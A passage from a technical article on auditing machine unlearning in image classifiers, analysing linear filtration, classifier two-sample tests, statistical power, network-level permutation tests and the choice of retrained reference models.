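| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.148 | 0.416 | 0.421 |
| Random forest | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.279 | 0.276 |
| AdaBoost | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.219 |

Each score is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, so the highest of the three algorithms' scores for a method is the most informative. For airplanes, the highest score is 0.609 after deletion and 0.146 after normalization. Normalization came much closer than deletion to the reference models on all three algorithms' scores.

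Randomization and zeroing did no better than deletion on airplanes and much worse on all other classes. Both move the average airplane logits to values unrelated to what airplanes look like. They also disturb the logits of other images, because F acts on every image whose logits partly resemble those of an airplane.

The 2022 journal version adds a fifth method, transfer, which keeps the feature extraction fixed and retrains only the last layer. Baumhauer and colleagues report advantages of 0.840 to 0.952 for airplanes and 0.819 to 0.949 for the remaining classes. These are the highest scores of any method, even though the new last layer never trained on an airplane. Because the scores are about as high for classes that were not removed, such as cats and ships, they probably reflect a general difference between training a last layer on fixed features and training a whole network at once.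 A high score therefore does not necessarily reflect a memory of the removed class.

Wider networks were easier to tell apart. These are the nearest-neighbour scores at the three widths.

| Width p | Removed class, deletion | Removed class, normalization | Remaining classes, deletion | Remaining classes, normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.290 | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| 256 | 0.609 | 0.146 | 0.115 | 0.148 |
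| 1,024 | 0.627 | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.174 |

Normalization reduced the score on airplanes by 70 to 76 per cent at every width. At the two larger widths, airplanes were then about as hard to tell apart as images of the other classes. Normalization slightly raised the scores on those other classes, and by more in the wider networks.

The method also worked with few images. When Baumhauer and colleagues estimated A from ten images per class, the nearest-neighbour score for airplanes was 0.193. It fell to 0.156 with 100 images per class and 0.146 with all 1,000. The scores on the remaining classes changed more, from 0.205 to 0.169 to 0.148. The samples came from the test set, so the filter was fitted to some or all of the images used in the audit. The result for 100 images suggests that this overlap mattered little, since nine-tenths of the test images played no part in that fit.

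### MNIST and faces: much of the difference remains

On the other two datasets the improvement was smaller.

| Removed class or classes | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deletion | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.641 |
| MNIST, normalization | 0.327 | 0.362 | 0.438 |
| AT&T Faces, deletion | 0.467 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| AT&T Faces, normalization | 0.381 | 0.454 | 0.462 |

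Normalization reduced the scores by about a third to just under a half on MNIST, but by only about a fifth on faces. AdaBoost still identified the source of a prediction 72 per cent of the time for the digit 0 and 73 per cent for the removed people. By the paper's criterion, the unlearned models' predictions are clearly distributed differently from those of the reference models. Of the three experiments, the one on faces is closest to the situation that motivated the method, in which one person owns all the data in a class.

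On the remaining classes, normalization and deletion scored almost the same. Their scores ranged from 0.041 to 0.098 on MNIST and from 0.149 to 0.266 on faces. Randomization and zeroing again did badly on MNIST, scoring 0.869 to 0.919 for the removed digit and 0.116 to 0.133 for the others.

### Accuracy

A removal method should not reduce accuracy on the remaining classes. At width 256, the CIFAR-10 networks averaged 69.2 per cent after either deletion or normalization, the same as the reference models. The original models averaged 68.1 per cent, but they could also misclassify images as the removed class. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at 97.1 per cent.

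Baumhauer and colleagues also counted how many test images had a different top label from the one they received after deletion. Randomization changed 20.1 per cent of the labels and zeroing changed 18.3 per cent. Among images of the remaining classes that the networks had labelled correctly after deletion, randomization changed 11.8 per cent and zeroing 10.3 per cent. Normalization changed 0.0 per cent of the labels in every category.

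### A second measure, with a baseline

Baumhauer and colleagues included one check that does not depend on training a classifier. They projected every prediction onto a random direction in the space of logits, which reduces each list of logits to a single number. They then used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the numbers from unlearned models with those from reference models. This statistic is the largest gap, over all thresholds t, between the shares of numbers at or below t in the two groups. It equals the advantage of the best classifier that only compares the projected number with a threshold. They averaged the statistic over 1,000 random directions.

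Two groups of identically trained networks will differ slightly by chance. To measure this difference, the audit compared two separately trained batches of 100 reference models, which gave a reference-against-reference baseline.

| Images | Deletion | Normalization | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, removed class | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| MNIST, removed class | 0.184 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10, remaining classes | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
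| MNIST, remaining classes | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.023 |

These values are far below the classifier advantages because a random direction usually shows little of any particular difference, but the ranking is the same. After normalization, the statistic for the removed class was still about two and a half times the baseline on CIFAR-10 and six times the baseline on MNIST, so some of the difference remained. Baumhauer and colleagues report no such baseline for classifier advantage, so their 0.146 can be compared only with the theoretical value of zero.

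### Normalization adds the same number to every logit

The definitions of the four variants imply that normalization and output-unit deletion produce exactly the same probabilities on every image, which changes how the results should be read.

To see why, compare the matrix B in the two cases. Only the first column differs, and there normalization adds the same constant s to every entry. Multiplying this difference by A⁻¹ gives a matrix whose rows are all identical, each being s times the first row of A⁻¹. For an image with logits ℓ, then,

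normalized logits = π(ℓ) + s · c(ℓ) · (1, 1, …, 1),

where c(ℓ) is the first entry of A⁻¹ℓ. This number has a simple meaning. Any list of logits can be written as a weighted sum of the class averages a₀ to aₖ₋₁, and c(ℓ) is the weight on a₀, or roughly how much the image looks like the removed class to the original model.

Deletion gives the term π(ℓ). Normalization adds s · c(ℓ) to every remaining logit. This number varies from image to image but is the same for every class within an image, so softmax cancels it.

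In the three-class example, an image whose logits equal the average for the removed class has logits (6, −1, −3). Deletion gives (−1, −3) and normalization gives (4, 2). The two logits differ by 2 in both cases, so both methods give probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119.

Now take an image of class 1 with logits (3, 3.2, 2.5). In this example c(ℓ) is the first logit divided by 6, or 0.5. Deletion gives (3.2, 2.5). Normalization adds 5 × 0.5 to both and gives (5.7, 5.0), so the top label is still class 1, with the same probability as after deletion, 0.668. Zeroing replaces (−1, −3) with (0, 0), which raises the entries by 1 and 3. Multiplied by c(ℓ), these increases add 0.5 and 1.5 to the image's logits and give (3.7, 4.0), so the network wrongly labels the image as class 2.

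The published results fit this exactly. Identical probabilities give identical labels, and normalization changed 0.0 per cent of the labels. The average cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probabilities, was also the same for deletion and normalization at every width. It did not change even when Baumhauer and colleagues estimated A from ten images per class. The algebra holds for any invertible A, so a poor estimate affects only the size of the added number. The definitions therefore guarantee the unchanged accuracy, so it is not evidence that the method worked well on these networks.

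The whole fall in classifier advantage on CIFAR-10, from 0.609 to 0.146, therefore came from a change in the overall level of the logits. If the original model's training on airplanes left a trace in the proportions among the remaining probabilities, normalization did not remove it.

This also changes how to read two other pieces of evidence in the paper. One is a chart of the average probabilities that networks gave to each remaining class when shown airplanes. These probabilities match those of the reference models well after normalization but not after randomization. The chart omits output-unit deletion, which would have given the same values as normalization.

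The other is a model inversion attack, which adjusts an image by gradient ascent to reconstruct what a class looks like. On a small network trained on four faces, the attack still produced a good likeness of the removed person after deletion, but only a badly distorted one after normalization. If two networks give the same probabilities on every input, the gradients of those probabilities are also the same, so an attack based on probabilities alone should have produced the same face from both networks, given the same starting point and settings. The difference between the pictures presumably also comes from the level of the logits.

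### Why deletion leaves the logits too low

Baumhauer and colleagues expected the remaining logits to be too low on images of the removed class. The way networks learn may explain why. When a network trains on an image, the cross-entropy loss pushes each logit in proportion to the correct probability (1 for the true class and 0 for the others) minus the predicted one. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the pushes sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the sum of the rows of W therefore keeps its random starting value. If that value is small, each image's logits sum to roughly zero throughout training.

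Suppose an original model with ten classes gives an airplane picture an airplane logit of 9. The other nine logits must then sum to about −9, an average of −1. After deletion, only these nine remain. A reference model has only nine logits from the start, and they sum to about zero on every image, including airplanes. A distinguishing classifier could therefore tell the two kinds of model apart from the average logit alone. This explanation is exact only for plain gradient descent. Training methods such as Adam, which scale each weight's update separately, need not preserve the sum.

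Deletion does less harm to the scores of the remaining classes for the same reason. On a picture of a cat, the airplane logit is usually not large, so dropping it hardly changes the average of the others.

Normalization corrects the level only on average. For a remaining class, the weight c(ℓ) averages zero over the images used to estimate A, but it is positive or negative for individual images, and their logits move up or down accordingly. This extra scatter is a likely cause of the slightly higher scores on the remaining classes. When the estimate of A is rough, c(ℓ) also no longer averages zero over the class as a whole, which would account for the rise from 0.148 to 0.205 when the sample fell to ten images per class.

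### Logits or probabilities as the auditor's input

An auditor who sees only probabilities cannot distinguish normalization from output-unit deletion, because any classifier would receive the same data in both cases and get the same score. Taking logarithms of the probabilities would not help, since the added number cancels there too.

The paper's results don't show what this common score would have been, because its classifiers all worked on logits. The total variation distance between unlearned and reference models is no larger for probabilities than for normalized logits. If 0.146 were close to the true distance for normalized logits, an auditor with only probabilities would find at most a small difference and would judge plain deletion nearly as good as retraining. But 0.146 is only a lower bound on that distance.

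Results on larger networks suggest that normalized probabilities do differ from those of retrained models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained models favour the most similar remaining class more strongly than rescaled probabilities do, and normalization produces these rescaled probabilities. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) measured how often a network with a class removed chooses the same top label as a retrained one. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed each of five classes in turn. Masking the removed class's logit, which amounts to output-unit deletion, brought accuracy about as close to that of a retrained model as any removal method they tested. Yet on images of the removed class, the masked network chose the same label as the retrained one only 62.4 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-100 the figure was 45.0 per cent. Normalization would have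 scored the same as masking on both datasets. Two separately retrained networks would also disagree on some images, so the target is below 100 per cent, but finding out how far below would require comparing retrained models.

Some audits use only probabilities. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), a membership inference attack receives softmax scores and reduces each prediction to four features: the loss, the largest probability, the gap between the two largest, and the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Adding the same number to every logit changes none of these features.

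Audits that use raw logits have the opposite weakness, since a developer can improve the score without changing any prediction. One such audit is the truck detector of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, trained this time on the unlearned model's own truck logits. In the three-class example, with automobiles as class 0 and trucks as class 1, the average truck logit is 6 on trucks and 0 on the other remaining class, so a detector might set its threshold at 3. After deletion, an average automobile has a truck logit of −1 and the detector rejects it. After normalization, the logit is 4 and the detector accepts it, although the probability of "truck" is 0.881 in both cases.

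The level of the logits can also make a sound unlearning method appear to fail. Adding 100 to every logit in one of two batches of reference models would not change the models' predictions, and none of them has seen the removed class. A classifier working on logits would still separate the batches perfectly.

The argument for using logits anyway is that weak unlearning is defined by comparing them. A difference in logit level reveals that a network once had another class only to outsiders who can read the logits, so correcting it gives no protection when outsiders see only probabilities.

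Newer methods that filter outputs have to change the proportions among the remaining classes to achieve anything beyond deletion. Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, describe linear filtration as the closest predecessor of their own filter, which works on probabilities and needs no access to W. For each image, their filter blends the rescaled probabilities that deletion would give with a fixed distribution estimated from images of the removed class. The weight on the fixed distribution is what remains of the removed class's probability after the filter projects out that class's average prediction. Peng and colleagues describe this remainder as relatively small, so the result should often be close to deletion. Their comparisons with two other unlearning methods, UNSIR and NHLE-CWM, do not show whether the filter improves on deleting the output unit.

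An auditor with access to the logits can find out how much of a classifier's score comes from their level. For each image, the auditor subtracts the mean of the remaining logits from each of them, so in the three-class example (−1, −3) and (4, 2) both become (1, −1). These centred logits contain the same information as the probabilities, so a classifier trained on them can respond only to proportions. Comparing its score with that of a classifier trained on the raw logits would show, for instance, whether the 0.438 that remained on MNIST after normalization came from an imperfect correction of the level or from proportions that the filter did not change.

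## When a low score is evidence: classifiers, samples and models

On images of airplanes, linear filtration reduced the classifier advantage from 0.609 to 0.146. To infer from a low score that unlearned and reference models give similar predictions, an auditor needs three premises:

1. the distinguishing classifier is close to the best possible one;
2. the test data contain enough predictions to put the measured score near the classifier's true advantage;
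3. the predictions are independent enough to count as separate observations.

Baumhauer and colleagues assumed the first premise, and they reused their networks, which puts the third in doubt.

### How a classifier becomes a statistical test

A classifier two-sample test uses a classifier's accuracy on data it did not train on to decide whether two distributions are equal. If they are, each answer has a one-half chance of being correct, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* calculates how much the accuracy varies by chance. With n independent answers, the accuracy varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so the advantage varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n.

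With 1,000 independent predictions, that standard deviation is 0.032. A measured advantage of 0.10 is more than three standard deviations above zero, so the probability that chance alone would produce a score that high, called the p-value, is less than one in a thousand.

The calculation holds for any classifier, good or bad, so a high score always refutes equality, but a low score may only mean that the classifier failed to detect the difference.

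The probability that a test detects a real difference is its power. For a classifier with true advantage a, the paper's formula amounts to

power ≈ Φ((a√n − 1.645) / √(1 − a²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The number 1.645 belongs to a one-sided test that wrongly rejects equality 5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 independent predictions and a true advantage of 0.05, the power is 47 per cent. Doubling the number of predictions raises it to 72 per cent. Keeping the 1,000 predictions but finding a classifier with a true advantage of 0.10 raises it to 94 per cent.

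The classifier's training and test sets come from the same limited supply of data. A flexible classifier can learn complicated differences but needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. A simple classifier needs less training data but misses more differences.

### Classifiers that miss a real difference

A neural classifier can completely miss a large difference between two distributions. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, fitted a single Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The best possible classifier can tell the two apart with an accuracy of 0.65, an advantage of 0.3. Their neural classifier reached an accuracy of only 0.5, an advantage of zero, when it had few samples, and it did about as badly when it had too few hidden units. They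 warn that anyone who wants a low score can get one by putting too little effort into the classifier. This is a risk when developers audit their own unlearning methods, because they want a low score.

Tests that do not use a classifier can also miss differences between unlearned and retrained models. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* applied several tests to four approximate methods of unlearning ten random CIFAR-10 images. Each run compared 500 unlearned models with 500 retrained ones. Three of the tests rejected equality in every run for all four methods. Another test, KALE, relies on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. It rejected equality in 20 per cent of runs for one method and in none for the other three.

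Baumhauer and colleagues would use a classifier's scores to rank unlearning methods even if the classifier is imperfect. On CIFAR-10, all three of their classification algorithms gave normalization by far the lowest score on airplanes, but the order of the other three methods depended on the classifier. Nearest neighbours gave deletion the lowest score of these three and zeroing the highest, while AdaBoost reversed the order.

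The gaps behind this reversal were small and may be due to chance. But a ranking can also fail systematically when different methods leave different traces and the classifier is sensitive to only some of them. Suppose a classifier responds mainly to the overall level of the logits. A method that corrects the level but leaves large errors in the proportions between classes will score better than one with accurate proportions and a slightly wrong level. Developers make this failure more likely when they tune a method against one classifier.

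An auditor can't prove that a classifier is the best possible, but three checks make a low score more credible.

- **Try several algorithms.** The highest score is the most informative, but the auditor should choose the algorithm on a separate set of networks, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.
- **Vary the amount of training data.** If the score is still rising when the classifier trains on all the available networks, more networks would probably raise it further.
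- **Include a known difference.** The classifier should get a high score on models that have clearly not been retrained. In the 2020 audit, output-unit deletion served this purpose. Its score of 0.609 shows that the nearest-neighbour classifier could find a large difference in this kind of data, although it might still have missed a subtler one.

### Guesses discard information

Most classifiers compute a score for each prediction, such as an estimated probability that it came from an unlearned model. They guess "unlearned" if the probability is above a cutoff, usually 0.5. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this treats nearly certain and very doubtful answers alike, which greatly increases the variance of the result. An alternative is to compare the average score on the two samples.

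If the scores for the two kinds of model follow bell curves of equal width whose centres differ slightly, a test that counts correct guesses needs about 57 per cent more predictions (π/2 times as many) than one that compares average scores to reach the same power. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the true difference between their averages is also at most the total variation distance, so a test on averages can support the same kind of conclusion.

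The usual cutoff can be a poor choice even when the classifier has learned something. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) built two distributions that differ only in that 1 per cent of the second comes from a shifted cluster. They used a random forest to classify 10,000 samples from each.

| Cutoff | First distribution, labelled "second" | Second distribution, labelled "second" | Advantage | p-value |
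|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,879 | 4,850 | −0.003 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75 | 0.006 | 0.0009 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, random variation among thousands of doubtful cases hid the few clear ones. At 0.7, the classifier output "second" so rarely that 75 against 13 was strong evidence. An unlearning method that left an obvious trace in one prediction out of a hundred would produce a similar pattern. Its classifier advantage would be close to zero, and the usual test could easily miss the trace.

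### A thousand predictions from one network

The 60,000 test predictions for each class in the CIFAR-10 audit came from only 60 networks. Chance differences in training affect all of a network's predictions. A network whose logits happen to be high on one airplane will often have high logits on others, so a classifier that is wrong about one of a network's predictions is more likely to be wrong about that network's other predictions.

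Let ρ be the correlation between the classifier's successes on two predictions from the same network. With n predictions in total and m per network, the standard error of an advantage near zero is

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / n).

For 60 networks and 1,000 images, this gives the following values. The last column is the power to detect a true advantage of 0.05.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent predictions | Standard error | Power |
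|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 0.004 | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | about 1,180 | 0.029 | 53% |
| 1 | 60 | 0.129 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard error seven times as large. An auditor who ignored it would believe the test wrongly rejects equality 5 per cent of the time, when the true figure would be about 41 per cent. Ignoring it is just as harmful when the score is low, because the auditor would wrongly think the test was very unlikely to have missed a real difference.

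There is a simple way to get the standard error without estimating ρ. For each test network, the auditor records the share of its predictions that the classifier labels "unlearned". The advantage is the average share among the 30 unlearned networks minus the average share among the 30 reference networks. The audit therefore has 60 observations, one per network, and the standard error is

√(s₁² / 30 + s₀² / 30),

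where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the shares within the two groups. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11, so that roughly two-thirds of the networks would have shares between 39 and 61 per cent. The use of the same images for every network does no harm here. If the classifier tends to answer "unlearned" on a particular picture regardless of the kind of network, the subtraction cancels that tendency.

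Baumhauer and colleagues do not report how much these shares varied. The score of 0.146 after normalization would be about five standard errors above zero if the correlation were 0.05, but only about one if it were complete.

Another measure would not solve the problem. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 methods and assumes independent observations for most of them.

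### Splitting and shuffling by network

The standard classifier two-sample test shuffles all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. This is a mistake in an unlearning audit, because predictions from the same network would end up in both sets.

Suppose an auditor compares two batches of reference models, so the true advantage is zero, and each network's logits have a characteristic level. If the auditor splits the predictions into training and test sets at random, the classifier can learn that logits around one level come from network 17 in the first batch and logits around another come from network 142 in the second. It will then label the test predictions correctly without having learned any general difference between the batches. Splitting by network, as the 2020 audit did, prevents this.

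The same rule applies to the p-value. A permutation test estimates how large a score chance would produce by shuffling the labels many times. For unlearning, the auditor should shuffle labels among whole networks:

1. Train the distinguishing classifier on one set of networks and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each test network, compute the share of predictions that the classifier labels "unlearned".
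3. Shuffle the true labels among the test networks, keeping the number of each kind the same, and recompute the advantage.
4. Repeat this B times and count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If the two kinds of network have the same distribution, the real labelling is no more likely than any other to give the highest score. This argument requires the networks to be independent, but predictions from the same network can be correlated in any way. Shuffling individual predictions would break that correlation and make the chance scores look much less variable than they are.

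The number of networks limits how small the p-value can be. With three unlearned and three reference test models, there are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 ways to assign the labels. Even if every unlearned model has a higher share than every reference model, the one-sided p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to a million would not change this. The smallest possible p-value falls to 0.014 with four models of each kind (70 labellings) and to 0.004 with five (252 labellings).

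These counts exclude the networks used to train the classifier. An auditor with too few networks to set some aside can use all of them for both training and testing through cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some networks for testing. The auditor must then repeat the whole process, including training the classifier, for every labelling.

### Auditing a procedure and auditing one delivered model

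Classifier advantage describes an unlearning procedure rather than a single network, so the auditor has to train each original model separately and apply the procedure to it. Ten unlearned models made from the same original are not ten independent samples, because they share the random effects of its training.

A customer or regulator usually wants to know about one delivered model, which is a single draw from the networks that the procedure could produce. Training a classifier to separate the delivered model's predictions from those of one reference model would be pointless, because the classifier might get a high score even on two networks that had never seen the removed class. Two reference models can differ in the level of their logits or in the mistakes they make, and a classifier could learn these differences and recognise them on new images.

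A better question is whether the delivered model is unusual among reference models. Before the test, the auditor chooses a statistic, such as the share of images of the removed class on which a classifier answers "unlearned". The classifier must have trained on other networks. The auditor then computes the statistic for the delivered model and for R new reference models. If the delivered model is just another draw from the reference distribution, each of the R + 1 networks is equally likely to have the highest value. The p-value is

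(1 + number of reference models with a value at least as high) / (R + 1),

and it can't be smaller than 1/(R + 1). It takes 19 reference models to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. With three, the smallest possible value is 0.25, however strange the delivered model looks.

A delivered model that falls in the middle of the reference values has passed only a weak test. The procedure might have produced an obviously different network on another run. A good score for the procedure describes the runs the auditor sampled, and it applies to the delivered model only if the developer made that model in the same way.

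### What an equivalence margin adds

Failing to reject equality does not show that two distributions are equal, because the test may have had too little power, as Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. Equality is also an unrealistic standard for approximate unlearning. If the unlearned and reference distributions differ at all, a good enough classifier will detect the difference given enough networks. The same unlearning procedure could therefore pass a small audit and fail a large one.

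An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin θ, the distance below which a difference is too small to matter. The test assumes that the true distance is at least θ, and the auditor declares the distributions equivalent only if the data are strong evidence against that assumption. The usual 5 per cent rule limits the risk of approving an inadequate procedure, and a small or noisy audit will normally fail to establish equivalence.

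For one classifier's advantage, such a test can simply use an upper confidence limit. The auditor adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured score and checks whether the result is below θ. If the standard error is 0.029, even a score of zero has an upper limit of 0.048, so the audit cannot show that the advantage is below a margin of 0.04. With a standard error of 0.129, the limit would be 0.21.

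This limit applies only to the classifier that the auditor used. If that classifier is poor, the total variation distance may be far above its advantage, however precisely the advantage is measured. Liu and Gandy avoid training a classifier by using the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap in average value that any function from a fixed family shows between the two distributions. Their result depends instead on the choice of family, and a small discrepancy does not guarantee a small total variation distance. For example, if two distributions form very fine, interleaved stripes, any smooth function would have almost the same average on both, but a perfect classifier could easily separate them.

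Small margins are also hard to test reliably. Liu and Gandy found that a common test based on the normal approximation can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. Their alternative, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, controls this error better but has less power.

The hardest part is choosing θ. Liu and Gandy suggest setting it from the data, as the smallest margin at which the test would have a chosen level of power. An auditor can learn from this margin what the experiment can establish, but a regulator needs to know what difference is acceptable, and a small experiment would get a large margin. A limit on the total variation distance at least has a direct meaning. With θ = 0.05, an outsider who sees one prediction and has no other information can guess its source correctly at most 52.5 per cent of the time.

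The same margin can be much stricter for some networks than for others. Suppose the logits are independent and normally distributed, and unlearning shifts each of them by a quarter of a standard deviation. With nine remaining classes, the best possible advantage is 2Φ(0.375) − 1 = 0.29. With 99, it is 0.79, because the small shifts add up. Bischoff and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with shifts of this size.

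### A lower bound with a stated confidence

If the audit does find a difference, its size is more useful than the fact that a test rejected equality. Michel and Näf construct a number that exceeds the total variation distance with a probability of at most 5 per cent, or another chosen level. They call it a high-probability lower bound. For a classifier with a fixed cutoff, it is

lower bound = measured advantage − 1.645 × standard error.

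The true advantage is at most the total variation distance, so the lower bound can be too high only if the measured score exceeds the true one by more than 1.645 standard errors. Under the normal approximation, this happens 5 per cent of the time. If the bound is negative, the auditor reports zero. Michel and Näf calculate the standard error for independent samples, so an unlearning audit should use the standard error across networks instead. If ρ were 0.05, the score of 0.146 would give a lower bound of about 0.10.

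Without the variation between networks, it is still possible to get a more cautious bound. Lu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. Applied to the shares from M test networks, half of each kind, it subtracts

√(2 ln(1/δ) / M)

from the measured advantage, where δ is the permitted probability of error. For 60 networks and δ = 0.05, this is 0.316. The deletion score of 0.609 then gives a lower bound of 0.293, whatever the correlation within networks. Because 0.609 was the highest of three algorithms' scores, a careful auditor would divide δ by three, which lowers the bound to 0.240. The 2020 audit therefore established a substantial difference between deletion and retraining. For normalization, the same method gives a bound of zero, so the published classifier scores alone neither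 prove a remaining difference nor rule one out.

Choosing the best cutoff after seeing the test results invalidates the simple bound. Michel and Näf also give an adaptive bound that accounts for the search over cutoffs. In their example with the 1 per cent cluster, the adaptive bound was above zero, while the bound with a cutoff of 0.5 was zero.

### Reporting an audit

Every classifier advantage should be reported with a baseline that compares reference models with other reference models. To get this baseline, the auditor trains a second batch of reference models and audits it in the same way as the unlearned models, with the same number of networks, images and classifiers. Bischoff and colleagues do the equivalent for generative models, comparing the distance between model and data with the distance between two samples of the data.

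If the two batches come from the same recipe, their true advantage is zero, so repeated baseline scores should scatter around zero. An average clearly above zero reveals a fault in the audit, such as a split that put the same network in both the training and test data. The spread of the scores shows how large a score can arise by chance. A single baseline score has no spread, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with different divisions of the networks or use the permutation test alongside the single comparison.

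A sound audit would then go as follows.

1. Before looking at any results, fix the recipe for the reference models, the prediction statistics, the statistical tests and the equivalence margin.
2. Train the original and reference models independently, including a second batch of reference models for the baseline.
3. Divide the networks into one set for training the classifiers, one for choosing between them and one for the final test.
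4. Check that the chosen classifier detects a known difference, such as output-unit deletion.
5. For each class of image, report the advantage for the unlearned models and for the baseline, together with the number of test networks and the standard error across them.
6. Add a p-value from shuffling whole networks, a lower confidence bound and an upper limit to compare with the margin, and state that the upper limit applies only to this classifier.
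7. Retrain the classifier several times and report how much the score changes. Lu and colleagues separate this variation from the error due to a limited test set, because a larger test set does not remove it.

Training networks takes most of the effort. Suppose the correlation within networks is 0.05, the true advantage is zero, and the auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of showing that the classifier's advantage is below 0.05. The auditor then needs about 63 test networks of each kind with 1,000 images per class, about 74 with only 100 images, and 62 even with unlimited images.

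## Choosing the reference models

A careful audit can show that unlearned models differ from reference models. To conclude that the class was not removed, the auditor must also assume that only the removed class's data could have caused the difference. That assumption can fail if the two sets of models were trained with different recipes, which include the number of passes over the data, the batch size (how many images the network processes before each update) and other settings. A classifier may then distinguish the models by the effects of their recipes rather than by any remaining influence of the class.

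### Retrained networks that fail the test

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* demonstrates the problem in its experiment on unlearning ten random CIFAR-10 images. The standard reference models were small convolutional networks trained without those images for 10 epochs (passes over the data) in batches of 128. The experimenters also trained two other groups of networks from scratch on the same remaining images, one for only 5 epochs and the other in batches of 256.

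Four tests compared two groups of models, one with shorter training and one with larger batches, with the standard references in ten runs. When the tests allowed no difference (ε = 0), three of them rejected both groups in every run. The fourth, KALE, rejected the group with shorter training in half the runs and never rejected the group with larger batches.

Allowing a small difference did not solve the problem. The hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε Q(S) over all events S, so it is positive only if some event is more than e^ε times as likely under P as under Q. A tolerance of ε = 0.1 would cap classifier advantage at 0.05. With that tolerance, a test based on this divergence still rejected shorter training in all ten runs and larger batches in four. It never rejected random labelling, an approximate method that trains the original network on the deleted images with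 random labels and then continues training on the rest.

On this test, a network that had seen the images and was then edited looked better than one retrained without them. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of each rejection rate. If the true rate were 25 per cent, ten runs would still produce no rejections about 6 per cent of the time. But chance can't plausibly explain ten rejections for one network and none for the other.

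The training recipe was unusually important because so few images were deleted. Deleting ten images out of tens of thousands has little effect on a network, while halving the training time can affect every prediction. Removing a class from CIFAR-10 deletes a tenth of the data and changes how the network classifies a whole kind of image, so the recipe should explain a smaller share of a high score such as 0.609. It could still account for much of a low score.

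### The same recipe on fewer images

Training the original and reference models with the same recipe is the obvious solution, but the auditor must choose whether to match epochs or updates, because removing a class shrinks the training set. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class. In batches of 128, one epoch takes 391 updates on the full data and 352 without one class. After 10 epochs, the original model has had 3,910 updates and the reference model 3,520.

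The choice of reference models can affect the score because logits often keep growing as training continues. After a network labels its training images correctly, further training can still reduce its loss by scaling up its logits. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and logits of 4 and 0 give it 0.98. A distinguishing classifier could detect this difference from either logits or probabilities.

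The unlearning procedure may involve more training. If a developer fine-tunes an original model for two epochs after its first ten, the unlearned model has had twelve. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) accounts for this by defining the reference as a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure, but with an empty deletion request. In the example, each reference model would also get two extra epochs, so a classifier could no longer identify the unlearned models by their additional training. This makes no difference for linear filtration, because a filter with no class to remove leaves the network unchanged.

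This kind of reference needs a safeguard, because a procedure that replaced every network with the same useless one would make the unlearned and reference models identical. Radić and colleagues also require the procedure to return a network close to the one it received when asked to unlearn nothing.

An auditor can check how much a score depends on the recipe by training new reference models under a second acceptable recipe and running the same distinguishing classifier on their predictions. Suppose the classifier labels 70 per cent of the unlearned models' predictions "unlearned" and 20 per cent of the original reference models', an advantage of 0.5. If it labels 25 per cent of the new reference models' predictions "unlearned", its advantage is still 0.45, so the change of recipe explains little of the score. If it labels 65 per cent of them "unlearned", the advantage falls to 0.05, and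 retraining alone could account for most of what the classifier detected. The unlearning procedure might still have failed in that case, because a classifier trained against the second recipe could find some other difference.

### If any recipe is allowed

A much looser standard would accept any training recipe that uses only the remaining data. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) count unlearning as successful if the unlearned models match the results of at least one such recipe. They reason that a recipe of this kind cannot give a network information specific to the deleted data. They object to comparing only with the original recipe because this penalises networks that contain nothing from the deleted data but behave differently.

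An untrained network with random initial weights contains no information about the deleted data, and it is exactly what a "training process" that stops after initialisation would produce. A distinguishing classifier could easily separate such networks from trained reference models, so a high classifier advantage does not by itself prove that a network retains information about the class.

However, this standard is too weak for approving unlearned models. An untrained network would pass, even though its accuracy on the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes would be about 11 per cent. If developers could choose the recipe after seeing the results, they could also search for one whose networks happened to resemble the unlearned models.

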